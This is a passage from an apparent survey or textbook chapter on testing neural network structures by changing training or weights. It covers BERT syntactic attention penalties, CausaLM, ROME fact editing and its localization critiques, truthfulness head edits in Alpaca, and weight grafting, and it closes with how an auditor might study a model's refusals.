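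The theorem does not show that activation interventions on a black-box model are impossible or uninformative. Someone with access to the frozen classifier can overwrite any activation and compute the result exactly. They can also run the classifier on any photograph, so they could tell the two party classifiers apart by editing out the decorations. But the observational data don't show what a photograph would have looked like if the person had not smiled, and IIT doesn't supply this either. If we train a network to have separate variables for smiling and cheekbones, we can set either one and see how the classification changes, but we need to know how smiling affects real faces to decide whether changing the smiling variable should also change the cheekbone variable.

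## Changing the weights to test what a structure contributes

A trained network can depend on a component even if it could have learned the same behaviour without it. Network A, the adder in which L3 holds x + y, gives wrong sums if we overwrite L3. But if we trained a new network from scratch and penalised any hidden neuron that combines two inputs, it could learn the arrangement in Network B and still add perfectly.

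A structure may also help a network early in training and then do nothing in the finished model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) cites research suggesting that this is true of selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of input.

Activation interventions can test what a structure contributes to a finished network. To test whether ordinary training needs that structure, researchers have to change the training, because the question is about a training run that never happened. Interchange intervention training also changes the training, but researchers use it to install a structure rather than to run this test.

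### Training BERT without syntactic attention

In 2023, Chen and colleagues changed how BERT was trained, in a clear example of this approach. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and some of its attention heads come to focus on a word's syntactic neighbours, the words that it modifies or that modify it. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they picked the best head for each type of grammatical relation and counted how often those heads found the right word.

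Comparisons of fully trained models gave little evidence that the structure mattered for grammar. Across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starts, the strength of the structure did not correlate with how well the model filled in words or with its scores on BLiMP, a test in which the model should prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". Earlier researchers had found that removing specialised heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others, but a network may come to depend on a structure that it could have learned the task without.

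Chen and colleagues then measured the structure during training. BERT's error fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this period, and grammar scores began to rise soon afterwards. This order fits the idea that BERT's grammatical ability depends on the structure, but another change could have caused both.

To test the idea, they added a term to the quantity that training reduces:

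$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\,\in\,D(i)}\gamma(i,j), \qquad \gamma(i,j) = \max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ij} + \max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error on missing words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that modify word $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is a head's attention from word $i$ to word $j$. The maximum covers every head in every layer. If the strongest attention from "nests" to "ugly" is 0.8 and the strongest in the opposite direction is 0.3, then $\gamma$ for the pair is $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between a word and its modifiers, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations.

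The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps, with standard errors. GLUE is a collection of language tasks. The researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Error on missing words | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
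| Penalised throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

With the penalty, grammar scores were lower and no longer clearly showed a sudden improvement. When the researchers shifted the time at which syntactic attention formed, the improvement still came after it. This is much better evidence of a causal connection than comparing finished models, which had probably all acquired the structure and so could not show what BERT is like without it.

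The BLiMP average does not fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 50%, so the penalised models kept 17 of the 24 points by which ordinary BERT beats chance. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it has lost. Rewarding the structure left grammar scores unchanged and made the other two scores much worse.

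Studying only a finished model could not have produced the result in the last row. Suppressing syntactic attention briefly and then allowing it gave a slightly lower error than never suppressing it, apparently because the structure competes with another useful strategy early in training. The models did worst when the researchers stopped suppressing it at around 6,000 steps, while the other strategy was emerging. After longer suppression, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never came. The benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant in longer training runs.

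The other strategy seems to rely on more distant words. With the penalty on, BERT improved early at using long stretches of context, and its attention concentrated less on the nearest words. A word's syntactic neighbours are often right beside it, so the penalty may have discouraged attention to nearby words in general, which makes the result harder to interpret. A useful control would penalise attention to nearby words that have no grammatical link. Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty could have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention, but they think this would still be a form of internal syntax.

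When a penalty does no harm, the network may have learned a substitute strategy, so the result doesn't show that the original network made no use of the penalized structure. Later layers can similarly compensate for an ablated one within a single forward pass, but here training has had thousands of steps to build the replacement. Retraining also changes the random course of learning, so a single retrained model cannot show whether a difference comes from the penalty or from chance. Three runs per setting are enough to detect the large differences in the table, but give only a rough estimate of how much ordinary runs vary.

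### Making a model forget a concept

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used extra training to estimate how much a concept affects a text classifier. Suppose a classifier labels the sentiment of news articles, and we want to know whether its output depends on the politician an article is about or on the adjectives. The two are correlated, since journalists choose different adjectives for different politicians. The ideal test would compare each article with a version identical except for the politician, but such versions are hard to write. Deleting the name is not enough, because the rest of the text often reveals who the article is about.

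CausaLM changes the model's representation of the text instead of the text:

1. Take a second copy of the language model that the classifier is built on, such as BERT.
2. Train the copy further so that its representations no longer reveal the chosen concept. This training is adversarial, which means that one component tries to predict the concept while the copy learns to make it fail.
3. At the same time, train the copy to preserve related concepts that should stay the same, called control concepts.
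4. Compare the classifier's predictions using the original representation with its predictions using the new one.

In the example, the researcher would make the copy lose information about the politician but keep information about the adjectives. Without a control concept, the copy might lose both, and the comparison would attribute the effect of the adjectives to the politician. The choice of controls depends on the researcher's own causal model of how people write such articles, and it cannot be determined from the training data. Feder and colleagues tested the method on adjectives, topics, gender and race. They built four datasets, three of which contain altered versions of each text, so they could compare the method's estimates with directly measured effects.

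Amnesic probing also erases a concept from BERT's activations, but it does not change the weights. CausaLM makes the model forget the concept before it learns the classification task. A classifier that learns the task from the altered representation may rely more on other clues, and the comparison would then understate how much the original classifier used the concept. Feder and colleagues point out that a model unaffected by gender or race may still be useful for reducing bias.

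A later method, in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), trains a second model to imitate the original, which is left unchanged. The second model learns from the original's behaviour on real texts and on approximate counterfactual versions of them. The explanation comes from the second model, so its accuracy depends on how closely that model imitates the original.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

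Researchers can also change a few weights by calculation, without a new training run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this to test a claim about where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They first looked for the location with an activation intervention called causal tracing, which uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher stores all the activations.
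2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activations at one token and layer.

The indirect effect of that location is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second run and the third. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward and attention contributions separately at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's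 name.

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats a weight matrix $W$ in one feed-forward layer as a memory. A vector $k$ that represents the subject is the key, and $Wk$ is the value that the layer looks up. To replace a fact, ROME first searches for a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the key retrieves $v$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

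$C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps to protect other memories. For a small example, let $C$ be the identity matrix and the key be (1, 0), and suppose we want to change its value from (2, 0) to (5, 1):

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now retrieves (5, 1), while the key (0, 1) still retrieves (1, 3). On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success at changing the answer was not specific to ROME. Meng and colleagues considered it more important that an edit carry over to paraphrases and leave other facts unchanged.

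*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where tracing locates it, and finds little sign that they do. The study used ROME to edit each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at nine different layers. For each layer, it compared the success of the edits across facts with the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered around that layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

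Hase and colleagues also predicted an edit's success from the layer and the tracing result together. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. There was little variation left for tracing to predict, and much of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. But they also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing's contribution was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

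Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle layers could store any fact. This would explain why an edit need not target one exact layer, but not why edits also worked in early and late layers. Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. On their reading, tracing may still show where the model carries a fact, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that location, because it shows only where someone can change the model's output. Makelov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their work on dormant directions.

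Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how well edits work at randomly chosen locations. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had made the model's answers more truthful by using probes to select 16 heads and adding a vector to each one's output. When Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, it usually had little effect, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

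The contrast disappeared when the researchers used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The best edit at the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning attention weights in every layer, and the best edit at random heads was often just as good. When they edited single heads chosen at random, 5 of the 24 edits matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The earlier difference therefore came largely from how they had calculated the edit, since the probes and the added vectors both relied on the same activations.

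The form of the edit qualifies this result. If $o$ holds the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that combines them, the edit changes the activations after that layer from $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\,Wb$$

where training chooses the vectors $a$ and $b$. Wang and Veitch allowed $b$ to be non-zero only at the chosen heads but put no such limit on $a$. An edit "at" one head could therefore take information from every head in its layer and only had to write its result through that one. The other 19 single heads also fell short, so location did make some difference. Still, if several unrelated heads can control truthfulness equally well, successful control at one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is located there. Nor can anyone safely monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, because a change somewhere else could alter the model's answers.

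### Swapping weights between two versions of a model

An edit calculated to produce a certain answer may have nothing to do with how the model learned its own answers. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this by using only weights that training has already produced. They start with a pretrained model and a version of it fine-tuned on new facts, then run the pretrained model with some of its weights replaced by fine-tuned ones. The choice can change from token to token:

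$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\\ \theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_c(t)$ stands for the weights of component $c$ while the model processes token $t$, and the researcher sets each $\gamma_c(t)$ to 0 or 1.

Copying a layer's activations from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one would not isolate that layer as grafting its weights does, because the activations also depend on earlier layers. Suppose the earlier layers produce the value 1 in the pretrained model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. A later layer adds nothing in the pretrained model but adds twice its input in the fine-tuned one, which is 6. If we copy that 6 into the pretrained model, the result is 1 + 6 = 7, but part of the increase comes from the fine-tuned model's earlier layers. If we graft the later layer's weights instead,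 it adds twice the pretrained model's own value, and the result is 1 + 2 = 3.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on invented facts about which actors had appeared together. They gave each model a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and checked whether the right name was among its five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy close to zero.

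In some cases, one of the two places was enough by itself. The model can add the new fact to its representation of the actor as it reads the name, or recall the fact at the end from a representation that lacks it. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL did much better than the other models when only the last token kept its pretrained weights, which suggests that the model can retrieve the fact at tokens in between and pass it on.

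To find out which components recall facts, the researchers used a known weakness of language models. A model that learns "A starred with B" often fails to learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on a single direction, so that it learned the type of task but not the answer to the reversed question, and another on both directions. In Gemma and Llama, they could transfer most of the missing knowledge at the last token by grafting only the feed-forward layers and the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs from the second model into the first. The rest of the attention mechanism mattered little once both models had learned the task. An earlier study had found that disabling attention did more harm than disabling feed-forward layers. The two results are compatible because a component may be essential to the task without containing the new fact.

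The invented facts came from a few sentence templates, but the pattern also held, more weakly, when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films. A graft still creates a combination of weights that training never produced. Some grafted models gave most of their probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because the parts didn't work together. A graft may therefore fail even if the grafted part contains the fact.

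### What an auditor can learn from a different model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a deployed model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a particular component. She could ask the developer to retrain the model with a penalty on that component. If the new model still refuses, it may have learned another way to do so, which the deployed model lacks. If it stops refusing, the penalty may have disrupted something else. Intervening on the deployed model's activations is a more direct test. Few auditors could obtain even one new training run of a large model, and they would need several to account for random variation between runs.

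This objection is decisive against using retraining as a substitute for examining the deployed model, but it is weaker when the question is about training itself. A developer deciding whether to discourage a structure in the next model needs to know what that model would learn instead, and she can't find that out by intervening on the current one. The BERT experiment answered a question of this kind, about how BERT models in general learn grammar.

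Weight grafting is more useful to the auditor, because it needs no new training if the developer has kept the model from before safety training. Nief and colleagues note that their method applies to most kinds of training after pretraining. The auditor could graft the later weights into the earlier model, a few components at a time, and see which ones cause refusals. But this would identify only what safety training changed. If refusal also relies on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the model learned in pretraining, both versions contain it and no graft between them will reveal it.
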